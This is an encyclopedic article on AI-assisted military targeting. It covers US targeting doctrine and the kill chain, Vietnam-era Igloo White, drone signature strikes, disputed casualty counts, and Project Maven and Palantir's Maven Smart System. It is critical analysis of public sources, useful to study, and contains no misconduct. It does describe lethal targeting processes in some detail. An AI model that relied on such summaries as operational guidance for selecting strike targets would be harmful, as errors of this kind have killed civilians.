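# AI-assisted targeting and algorithmic target recommendation in lethal operations

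## How a target is found, checked and struck

In AI-assisted targeting, software helps armed forces decide what or whom to attack. The software combines satellite and drone images, intercepted communications, phone locations and older intelligence files, and picks out objects or people that may be worth striking. A person then formally approves each attack. American, Israeli and Ukrainian forces have used such software in war.

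Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The distinction depends on whether a person makes the final choice and has little to do with how capable the software is. A program that recognises tanks in video is decision support when it runs on an analyst's screen, but it becomes part of an autonomous weapon when it runs in a drone that dives on whatever it recognises. Governments and lawyers disagree over whether one set of rules should cover both.

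The software is used within a much older staff process. Every military has its own version, and the American one is the easiest to study because several of its manuals are public. American staffs do not always follow those manuals, and Israeli or Ukrainian officers may follow different steps.

### The targeting cycle

The main American manual is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). It defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander may decide to act against. A target can be a building, an individual, equipment, an organisation or something "virtual", such as a website. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* states that a target is important only so far as its function enables something the enemy does.

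The targeting cycle is the staff process for choosing, checking, approving, striking and assessing targets. It has six phases:

1. **Objectives and guidance.** The commander sets the aims, the kinds of target that matter most, the criteria for identifying them and the officers who may approve them.
2. **Target development.** Analysts study the enemy's systems, pick out individual targets, check them and place them on lists.
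3. **Capabilities analysis.** Specialists match weapons to each target's weak points and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians.
4. **Decision and force assignment.** The commander approves a prioritised list, and planners assign aircraft, missiles or other forces to it.
5. **Mission planning and execution.** Units plan their own part in detail, confirm that the target is still valid and strike.
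6. **Combat assessment.** Staff work out what the strike achieved and whether to repeat it.

The phases overlap, and the results of the last feed back into the first.

How much of this process staff can complete without rushing depends on the time available. A deliberate target is one staff select and check in advance, usually a fixed site on a list. A dynamic target is one they find or confirm too late for the planned list and handle in minutes or hours. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile. Planners can schedule strikes on many mobile targets, and a known building can become a dynamic target if its importance suddenly changes. Some cases mix deliberate and dynamic targeting. For an "on-call" target, staff plan the attack in advance but wait for the target to appear.

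The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to both kinds of target, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target at the time of the strike.

### The kill chain

The fifth phase contains a shorter sequence, the kill chain, which runs from detecting one target to striking it and assessing the result. The American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

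In a strike on a missile launcher on a road, for example, a drone or radar first picks up something that might be a launcher (find). Operators point more sensors at it, confirm what it is, pin down its position and estimate how long it will stay within reach (fix). They keep it under observation (track), and if they lose it they have to go back to fixing, or even finding. In the next step, confusingly named "target", staff confirm that the launcher is a lawful objective within the commander's guidance, check it against restrictions, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and obtain a decision. A unit then receives the order and fires (engage), and someone takes a first look at the damage (assess).

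The "target" step combines most of what a deliberate target goes through in phases two to four. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that it can be slow because it has so many requirements. They add that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely on sensors, while targeting and engaging rely on labour and decisions. Software that speeds up only the sensor work will therefore send more candidates to the same number of people. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can shorten the process by carrying out every step itself, with a much shorter approval.

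### One building through the process

In a hypothetical case, analysts come to believe that the enemy's navy stores missile parts in a two-storey warehouse near a port. Two years later, a charity rents the north end and opens a clinic.

The warehouse first becomes an entry in a database. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (March 2026) describes the American database, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence body, keeps thousands of potential enemy locations. Each entry has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. Software can detect trucks in satellite images of the yard, classify them, and link those detections to intercepted messages that mention the same address. An analyst still decides whether the warehouse is a distinct facility and what it is used for.

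Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only designated producers may change a facility's core record, so anyone else who notices the clinic's new sign has to send them a request to correct it.

**Development.** A targeteer, a specialist in analysing targets, opens an electronic folder on the warehouse. It records what the building does for the enemy, what a strike should achieve, which parts are critical, what civilian objects stand nearby and what intelligence would be lost in a strike. The targeteer asks how soon losing the warehouse would affect the navy, how quickly the navy could rebuild it and whether there are stocks elsewhere. Software can fill the folder from other databases, model knock-on effects (such as how cutting a power grid affects fuel production) and rank the warehouse against other candidates. The targeteer must judge whether the evidence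 shows that the building is a missile store.

Target folders go out of date, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask staff to revalidate target graphics every five years in deliberate planning, and as quickly as possible before operations begin in a crisis. A clinic can open and close within five years. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted a warning printed in bold in their manual that, in extreme cases, careless target development can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

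**Vetting** checks whether the intelligence behind a nominated target is accurate and current. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, the agencies that do this include the CIA, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses imagery). Software can help by comparing new images with old ones and flagging changes, such as a fence or a second entrance, but a person has to interpret them.

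The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 doctrine makes this check optional. The commander asks for it when there is a high risk of mistaking what a target is, or when the target may serve civilians as well as the enemy. The doctrine does not require it for every target because that would overload the agencies and leave less attention for the hard cases. The commander is also not bound by the agencies' answers. Reserving experts for hard cases is sensible if staff can tell which cases are hard. The warehouse looks like an easy one because it has a tidy old file and no known controversy, so staff might not ask for the check.

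**The no-strike list.** Staff also compare the warehouse with a list of places that law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), such a place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, though a hospital is first due a warning. Staff must presume that a school or clinic inside a military base is still a school or clinic unless they confirm otherwise. (A *restricted* target is something else, a lawful target that forces may attack only in certain ways.)

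Software does this comparison well, since it amounts to laying one set of map outlines over another. But it can match only what someone has entered, so it will not flag a clinic that nobody has reported.

**Legal review.** A validation board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war, with a military lawyer advising. Three tests matter most, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis on a website about national security law, traces them to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions:

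- *Distinction*: forces may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives.
- *Proportionality*: forces may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- *Precautions*: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians.

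The United States has not joined the Protocol but follows much of this as customary law. An object's status depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, so a file that was accurate three years ago is not enough. If it is unclear whether the enemy is using a normally civilian building, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it is civilian.

Software can retrieve the relevant rules and earlier decisions, but it cannot settle what counts as "excessive". The commander has to judge that, because no common unit measures lives against military advantage. The lawyer works from the same target file as everyone else and may not catch an error in it. Just Security points out that, in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, a legal review that relied on the outdated database label would not have exposed the error.

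**Collateral damage estimation.** Next, specialists choose a weapon and forecast the harm to civilians and civilian objects. This is the most thoroughly computed part of the process, with models that predict the damage from the building's size, shape and hardness and the weapon's angle of arrival. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the imagery behind the estimate to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby.

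The analyst at this step is the first person to look at a recent picture, which may show ambulances outside the north end. But the analyst is mainly checking the target's surroundings. The 2015 instruction records a change of wording to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily this analyst's job, though a careful analyst might still raise the alarm.

A person makes the final judgment on the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding on a strike by numbers alone, and cases above a set level of concern go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

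**Approval.** Staff merge target nominations from different commands into a draft list in order of priority, and mark the point where they expect weapons or aircraft to run out. Software can sort and rank the nominations, but the commander, or an officer with delegated authority, accepts, amends or rejects the draft. A single approval may cover a great many buildings. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that approval usually falls to a three-star commander, or to someone more senior for sensitive targets.

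**Strike and assessment.** The unit plans its route and timing, using software for much of the calculation, and checks the target again before firing. If it becomes apparent that the warehouse is not a lawful objective, the force must cancel or suspend the attack. Software can compare images taken before and after the strike to measure the physical damage. Analysts judge whether the enemy can still use the building, whether the weapon performed as expected, what civilian harm resulted and whether to strike again.

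### Detections, nominations and approved targets

People use "target" to mean three different things. A detection is a claim, with a score attached, that part of an image looks like a particular object, such as a military truck. A target nomination is a proposal to strike an object or person, though at its earliest stage it means only that the object or person deserves study. An approved target is one that a commander has authorised forces to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep separate lists for entities that need more work, candidates awaiting validation, validated targets and the final prioritised selection.

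When an army or a company says its software produces a certain number of targets a day, it could be counting any of these. The difference matters because a false detection may waste a minute of an analyst's time, whereas a false approval can kill the people in the clinic.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff classify automation throughout the targeting cycle as decision support. In 2018 they wrote that no single tool covered the whole process, and they warned staff against relying on software in place of expertise. One of their examples is weather data that passes directly between machines, so the user does not know whether a forecaster has reviewed it or whether it has expired. A user might likewise not know whether anyone has reviewed a building's label or whether it is out of date.

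By 2026 software was doing far more of the work. The Washington Post reported that the Maven Smart System, an American military platform built by Palantir, suggested targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates, ranked them and helped to evaluate strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that humans would always make the final decisions and that the tools could reduce hours or days of work to seconds. Both statements can be true, because having a human make the final decision establishes who is responsible, but not how long that person spent reviewing the target or what they examined.

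### Evidence on secret systems

Almost none of these systems are open to outside inspection, so what outsiders know about them comes from partial sources. Each kind of source is more useful for some questions than for others.

| Kind of evidence | Questions it can help answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Archives and leaked files | What did an earlier system collect, and how did its own staff describe it? | Old or incomplete; the leaker chose the selection |
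| Official records | What did a military buy, and what rules did it set? | Rules may differ from practice |
| Field reports | How do units use the software, and how fast? | Users and suppliers may want to impress |
| Performance tests | How often does a model find or miss objects when the right answer is known? | Test images may not resemble the war |
| Insider testimony | How much did operators check, and under what pressure? | Few witnesses, often anonymous |
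| Statistical analysis | How many wrong flags follow from a given error rate? | Depends on inputs that outsiders must assume |
| Experiments on human checking | Do people catch a machine's mistakes? | Participants do not face real combat |
| Accident investigations | Which step failed in one particular strike? | One case, often with the findings withheld |
| Strike and casualty counts | How fast and how large was a campaign, and whom did it kill? | Seldom show which strikes involved software |

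## Archives and leaked files: targeting by sensors and phone data before Project Maven

The American military used computers to help pick targets half a century before Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought machine learning to drone video in 2017. Declassified histories describe the earlier effort in detail, and the officers who wrote them were often blunt about what went wrong. Records of the drone campaigns after 2001 are much less detailed and come largely from leaks.

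### Igloo White

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South by truck along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads through Laos. Laos was officially neutral, so the United States could not send in large numbers of ground troops to stop the trucks, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara turned to a 1966 proposal by the Jasons, a group of university scientists, to detect the traffic electronically and bomb it. The system, Igloo White, began operating in late 1967.

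Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes a network of about 20,000 sensors, which aircraft dropped in strings of five or six. Acoustic sensors, adapted from the Navy's submarine-hunting buoys, picked up engines and voices. Seismic sensors stuck in the ground and picked up vibrations, including those from wind, thunder and frogs, which analysts had to filter out. The sensors' radios were too weak to reach the control centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled around the clock to relay the signals. At the centre, two IBM computers stored a map of the known roads and the position of each sensor. When the sensors in a string went off one after another, staff could work out a convoy's direction and speed and predict when it would reach a given point.

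The centre used this information in two ways. CHECO, the Air Force's wartime history project, described the first in a once-secret report that went online in 2020. Staff combined sensor data with photographs and other intelligence, and each day nominated truck parks and depots as targets to the Seventh Air Force, which ran the strikes. For moving convoys, the computer estimated when trucks would pass set points on the road, and waiting jets bombed those points, often at night or through cloud. The crews usually saw no truck, so they used weapons that covered an area.

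The centre was soon detecting more truck movements than the Air Force could act on. CHECO estimated that in the 1969–70 dry season the centre passed only 4 percent of the movements it processed to the airborne command post, which passed about an eighth of those to a spotter or strike aircraft, or about one in 200 of all movements processed. The Air Force then let the centre radio aircraft directly, and by March and April 1971 it was passing on about 30 percent. Aircrews credited its reports with about a fifth of the trucks they reported hitting in those months, though CHECO pointed out that nobody could know how many the same crews would have found on their own.

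In *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history, Nalty (2005) puts the initial investment in the system at slightly over $2 billion, of which $1.68 billion went to surveillance equipment and $450 million to laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft. He puts the operating cost at about $200 million a year in one passage, but at least $2 billion more in total in another. Five years at $200 million would come to $1 billion, half the second figure.

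### Counting trucks

The Seventh Air Force claimed 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged over four dry seasons. In 1970–71 alone, aircrews reported 16,226 destroyed and 4,700 damaged. That was more trucks than analysts thought North Vietnam owned, yet reconnaissance aircraft kept photographing thousands of trucks.

Government officials had doubted such numbers from the start. The CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967* (1967) noted that pilots often could not tell a destroyed truck from a damaged one, that several crews might report the same truck, and that the North Vietnamese repaired wrecks or stripped them for parts. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency therefore agreed to count 75 percent of the trucks reported destroyed, and 25 percent of those reported damaged, as real losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the formula as throwing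 out 75 percent of the claims, which does not match the 1967 memo. The NSC's *Summary of Moose/Lowenstein Report on Laos* (1971), a White House digest of a Senate staff inquiry, recorded that most officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the figures by about 30 percent.

These discounts were rules of thumb. The Air Force also tried to check the claims directly, with worse results. In the 1969–70 season, a photo-reconnaissance wing received requests to verify 4,747 claimed kills. It obtained good pictures for most and confirmed 171. According to CHECO, the wing's commander accepted that some coordinates were wrong and that the North Vietnamese hid wrecks under the trees, but still thought the number confirmed should have been much higher.

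As another check, analysts used data from Igloo White's own sensors to estimate how many trucks had stayed in Laos, whether destroyed or still in use. They subtracted the trucks that drove back to North Vietnam from those that entered Laos. For 1970–71 this gave about 4,500, to which they added 1,500 for trucks that had entered undetected or had already been in Laos.

| Estimate for the 1970–71 season | Trucks |
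|---|---|
| Aircrew reports, destroyed or damaged | 20,926 |
| The same, less the 30 percent discount in the NSC summary | about 14,600 |
| The same, under the CIA formula of 1967 | about 13,300 |
| Trucks North Vietnam had to replace, from sensor data in CHECO | about 6,000 |

Headquarters in the Pacific had raised the same discrepancy a year earlier, and the Seventh Air Force had replied that much of the traffic used roads without sensors. The objection was reasonable, but as CHECO observed, if the sensors could not count the trucks coming in, they could not reliably measure the supplies going out either, and the command was using those supply figures to show that the campaign worked.

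The claims have had some defenders. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, found a rough match between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed. Nalty finds the import figures less persuasive. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, and its larger orders in 1971 could just as easily have been preparation for the offensive it launched the next spring. The sensor-based figure is also uncertain, but a great many trucks would have to have gone undetected to explain a gap of nearly 15,000.

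Deception was one reason the count was so far off. A North Vietnamese general said that his side could find the sensors and play them recordings of truck noise. Each false convoy could draw a real air strike, and the crew might then report fires and explosions from a road with no trucks on it. The larger problem was that nobody could inspect the road on the ground afterwards. Cloud completely hid the results of nearly 40 percent of the computer-timed strikes on trucks between July 1970 and March 1971. Crews of gunships, the aircraft with the highest scores, tried to videotape their hits, but interpreters could verify no more than half of those they examined, and a hit did not always destroy the truck. Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Seventh Air Force, doubted that anyone could prove the computer-timed strikes had killed a single truck.

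Estimates of the effect on supplies diverged even more widely. The Seventh Air Force reported that it had destroyed, or forced the enemy to use up, all but 11.7 percent of the cargo that entered Laos in the 1970–71 season. Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon, thought that more than two-thirds had got through over the campaign as a whole. The CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970) had warned that the method for estimating tons of lost supplies from pilots' reports gave results that conflicted with other intelligence.

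In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, many of which had come down the Ho Chi Minh Trail unnoticed. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, concluded that the sensors had mostly worked. The Americans had wrongly assumed that the sensors covered the whole road network, when they covered only the roads the Americans knew about. This kind of error is hard to notice from a control room, because a road without sensors looks the same on the screen as one without trucks.

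### Network-centric warfare

Igloo White shut down at the end of 1972, but the military kept pursuing the idea behind it. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka (1998) developed that idea into a theory in *Network-Centric Warfare: Its Origin and Future*. They argued that armed forces had organised themselves around platforms, such as ships, tanks and aircraft, each relying mainly on its own sensors. If a network linked them all, any unit could shoot at what any sensor had found. Commanders would decide faster than their opponents, and units with the same picture of the battle could coordinate without waiting for orders. The kill chain would shrink because information would no longer have to travel up one hierarchy and down another.

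During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers that drove off within minutes. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study the Air Force commissioned, found that crews on patrol saw launches on 42 occasions but located the launcher well enough to drop weapons on only eight. A faster link between sensor and aircraft might have helped. But crews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and the survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. Many of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys or ordinary tanker trucks, which looked much like launchers on radar and infrared. Faster targeting does not prevent such mistakes, and may make them more likely by leaving crews less time to identify the target.

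By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, targeting information reached aircraft far more quickly. On 7 April, a tip placed Saddam Hussein in a building in the Mansour district of Baghdad. A bomber already in the air received the coordinates and dropped four bombs about 12 minutes later. Saddam survived. Human Rights Watch (2003), in *Off Target*, counted 18 civilians killed in the strike and reported that none of the 50 air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders in that war had killed its intended target. It blamed the use of satellite phone signals to locate leaders, which gave positions accurate only to within about 100 metres. In a city, an area that size contains many houses, so the bombs hit the wrong places even though they were precise.

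American forces reached Baghdad in three weeks with fewer troops than in 1991, which supporters of the theory could cite in its defense. But the shared picture did not reach every unit. David Talbot's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) describes an Army battalion that took a bridge over the Euphrates and got almost no warning from the network that a large Iraqi force was about to attack.

### Signature strikes and phones as targets

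In the drone campaigns that followed, the United States was looking for individuals, often in places where it had few informants. Some strikes targeted known individuals, while signature strikes targeted unidentified people based on their pattern of behaviour, such as carrying weapons near a known militant compound. The CIA began carrying out signature strikes in Pakistan in 2008. In *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will*, Jo Becker and Scott Shane (2012) reported that State Department officials complained the criteria were too lax and joked that the CIA would take three men doing jumping jacks for a terrorist training camp.

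Even when the target had a name, the thing that operators followed was often a phone. Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald (2014), in *The NSA's Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program*, drew on leaked documents and a former drone operator to describe how it worked. Equipment on the aircraft imitated a mobile phone mast, so that the wanted handset or SIM card connected to it and revealed its position. The strike then went to the phone, on the assumption that its owner was holding it. The operator said that some Taliban leaders knew this and mixed up their SIM cards at meetings, and that others lent their phones to friends and relatives without knowing the risk. A spokeswoman for the National Security Council replied that American assessments did not rest on a single piece of information. (The National Security Agency also experimented with scoring whole populations of phone users, in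 a program called SKYNET.)

A strike in the Afghan province of Takhar in September 2010 shows how such an error can persist despite scrutiny. American forces had been tracking a phone they believed belonged to Muhammad Amin, a Taliban deputy governor, and they killed the man using it along with nine others. In *The Takhar Attack*, Kate Clark (2011) found that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, a well-known former commander who was travelling with an election campaign. Amin was alive in Pakistan. American officers told Clark that they had followed the phone, and continued to insist that the two men were the same person. Nobody had checked with people in Kabul who knew Amanullah. More surveillance of the phone would not have corrected the mistake, because it would only have gathered more information about Amanullah.

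### Counting the dead

The counting method made errors like this hard to find. Officials told Becker and Shane that the government counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Someone could at least check a claim about a destroyed truck by looking for the wreck, but correcting this count required evidence about who the dead were, and the people doing the counting had little reason to look for it.

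*The Drone Papers* (2015), a set of leaked military slides published by the news site The Intercept, contained figures for Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, its air strikes killed more than 200 people, of whom no more than 35 were the intended targets. Over one five-month period, nearly nine in ten of those killed were not the intended targets. The military labelled those who were not targets "enemy killed in action", and The Intercept's source said that it did so by default, even when it did not know who they were.

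Taliban commanders travel with other fighters, and some of the dead were surely such fighters, so these figures do not mean that nine in ten were civilians. The slides do not show how many were fighters. The Defense Department declined to discuss classified reports, so it neither disputed the numbers nor explained the label.

In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 US strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015 had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. These totals covered only strikes outside what the Obama administration called areas of active hostilities, so they excluded Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British group that compiled press reports and did some fieldwork, estimated that strikes killed between 380 and 801 civilians over the same period. The Long War Journal, a publication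 much more supportive of the strikes, counted 207 civilian deaths in Pakistan and Yemen alone.

The government replied that it had intelligence outsiders lacked, and that militants planted false reports of civilian deaths. It also denied treating every military-age man near a target as a combatant. Some of this is plausible, since local press reports from Pakistan's tribal areas were often thin. But the release gave no breakdown by country, year or strike, so nobody could use it to check how officials had classified the dead in a disputed case. In 2019 President Trump ended the requirement to publish annual figures.

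### What the files leave out

Archives and leaked files are most useful for showing procedures and the doubts of the people who carried them out. One military study in *The Drone Papers*, on operations in Yemen and Somalia, found that the President took 58 days on average to approve a target, after which forces had 60 days to strike. The study also criticized the overreliance on intercepted communications and the loss of intelligence that prisoners might have provided. Outsiders would have had trouble learning any of this from official statements.

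Archives and leaked files rarely show who was killed. Historians of Igloo White could compare claims with photographs and sensor logs because the Air Force had kept all three. The leaked slides came without the strike videos or the investigations. Operators of the Israeli systems in Gaza have talked to journalists, but the files that could confirm or correct their accounts are still secret.

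## Official records: Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began because American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days in front of the feeds. Outsiders know the project's history from memoranda, contracts, budget requests, speeches and a few studies by researchers with access to the units.

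On 26 April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work signed the memorandum that founded the project, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to automate or assist the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. It was to organise the labelling of data, buy or write algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. The first algorithms would detect objects, classify them and alert analysts, and the memorandum does not use the word "target". Work put the project under the Pentagon's intelligence chief and asked for monthly reports.

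Labelling the training images was the slow part. To train a computer-vision model, people mark and name the trucks, buildings or weapons in a great many images, and the model learns which patterns of pixels go with which name. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who led the team, described the work in July 2017 in *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, an official account from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Department of War. A large group of analysts and engineers was cleaning up the data, and a commercial company was helping with the labels. The team began with 38 classes of object. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said that AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon.

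The team started with six members, and its software was soon in use against Islamic State. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from intelligence staff who used the software.

### Google's withdrawal

Google, an early supplier, signed an 18-month contract in September 2017 that let the Pentagon use its AI tools on drone footage. By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, while the company insisted that the work was for "non-offensive" purposes (Fortune, 2018). The letter later passed 4,000 signatures, and at least a dozen people resigned. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Within a week Google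 published principles that ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance work. Kelleher (2018) attributed the principles to the months of argument inside the company.

Google's description was accurate but incomplete. Software that draws a box around a truck does not aim anything, but detection is the first step of the kill chain, and officers now order strikes from the same screens that show those boxes. Google has returned to military work, agreeing in 2026 to supply its technology for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

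### From drone video to artillery

Maven moved from intelligence into targeting largely because of one Army headquarters, the XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises around the world. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the fullest public account. The Army had first assigned an intelligence brigade to work with Maven. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and found allies in the corps, including Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer, and General Michael Kurilla, who later ran Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East.

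In 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to MeriTalk (2024), its deputy commander, John Cogbill, told a conference that the first exercises used algorithms to identify potential targets in surveillance data, then passed them digitally to a unit that could fire. Three years earlier, Cukor had said AI would not be selecting targets any time soon. In the exercises, a person still selected the targets, but from options the software proposed. Some of Probasco's interviewees remembered friction over the change, probably in part because money meant for intelligence analysis was now going to the artillery.

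Palantir, a data-integration company, began as one of the project's many suppliers. The contractor ECS Federal managed them, adding and dropping companies as needs changed. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies took part, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. Palantir first worked under ECS, then won a direct contract after becoming the main supplier of the user interface and workflow software. That platform is the Maven Smart System. "Maven" alone refers to the wider programme, which also produces the models that recognise objects in images.

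### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System starts with data such as satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, as cited by CSIS. Analysts previously had to consult separate systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Cukor said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it, which sounds like an impression rather than a measurement.

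A computer-vision model then scans the images and draws a yellow box around an object that resembles a launcher. An analyst can confirm or correct the label.

The platform then links the detection to its other records on the same thing or place. Its shared data model, which Palantir calls an ontology, treats each vehicle, building or military unit as a single object with every relevant record attached. A user who clicks on one point on the map can see a radar contact, an intercepted message and an old intelligence file about the same stretch of road. This probably saves more time than the yellow boxes do, but it can also spread mistakes, since everyone who clicked on the warehouse with the clinic would see what looked like a missile store.

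If the analyst thinks the launcher is worth striking, it becomes a nomination on a digital board like those offices use to track tasks. The target moves from one column to the next as staff check it, approve it and assign it to a unit. The platform passes the nomination up the chain of command. It also limits what each person can see by role and security clearance, so allied officers can use the same system without seeing everything in it.

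The software also matches weapons to targets. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or artillery within reach, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel before choosing one and ordering the attack. Afterwards, staff watch the site through the same sensors and store their damage assessments in the platform. Language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon set out to replace it in 2026, let users query the data in plain English.

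Stanley said in a March 2026 presentation, quoted by CSIS, that staff used to move a detection by hand through eight or nine systems to get from finding a target to striking it, and now do it all in one. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but it does not measure the quality of the decisions. The conclusion could be right, since analysts who no longer have to copy coordinates between screens have more time to think. That depends on whether commanders let them keep the time they save or give them more targets.

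### Twenty people and two thousand

The most widely quoted evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from the CSET study. Probasco's team attended a development exercise in June 2023 and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors until February 2024. Scarlet Dragon exercises began with simple simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets. At the 2023 event, the researchers watched company engineers teach soldiers and marines the software and note what frustrated them. The developers released changes every 90 days, timed so that they could soon test them in the next exercise.

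According to the study, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the 2003 cell could draw on more than 2,000 staff.

The comparison implies a very large saving in labour if it is sound, but Probasco gives no source for the 2003 figure and does not explain whether "performance" means targets per day, minutes per target or something else. The two headcounts may also include different kinds of staff. The 2003 figure seems to include people who supported the cell from outside, while the 20 were all in the cell itself and did not include the engineers at dozens of companies who maintained the software or the people who had labelled the images that trained it.

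The conditions also differed, because the corps was firing at practice targets on a range, with no enemy decoys and no civilians living nearby. The study does not report how many objects the cell misidentified, how many real targets it missed, or how long it spent on legal review and estimates of civilian harm. The Mansour strike in 2003 was fast, but it missed Saddam Hussein and killed civilians, so speed was hardly the main weakness of targeting at the time. A smaller staff could match the performance of 2003 and still repeat that mistake.

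Army leaders hope to go much further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, according to the study, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike one. A single commander would have to make one every 3.6 seconds. If the 20 people in the cell each made separate decisions, they would have 72 seconds for each one. Many dismissals are presumably easy, but 72 seconds is not long to find out whether a building has changed hands. In August 2024, Cogbill said the corps could complete a "target pass" in under a minute, C4ISRNet reported. He was probably referring to moving a target through the system to the unit that will fire, so it is unclear how much checking had already taken place.

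The study reveals more about how users treated errors. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off when they saw the accuracy fall. This is good evidence that people do not always accept what the software suggests. Unlike a new user in a war, however, these soldiers had engineers beside them and repeated exercises in which to learn the software's weaknesses. They also used it on a firing range, where somebody knows where the practice targets are, so a mistake is likely to be noticed.

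The study has limited independence from the Pentagon. CSET worked under an agreement with the corps, which supplied data and access, and its interviewees included Cukor and O'Callaghan, who had championed the system. Probasco set out to explain how the Army built the system, and judged that the details of its use were not appropriate to publish.

### Owners, contracts and users

Maven has changed hands several times. In 2022 the Biden administration split it up. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took the computer vision work, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for Maven Smart System licences and managed the functions that deal with text. *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported in October 2022 that Congress was holding up the move.

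In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the AI office to take over the platform within 30 days. He also ordered that it become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. In late November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still described this as a directive from leaders and did not report that it had happened.

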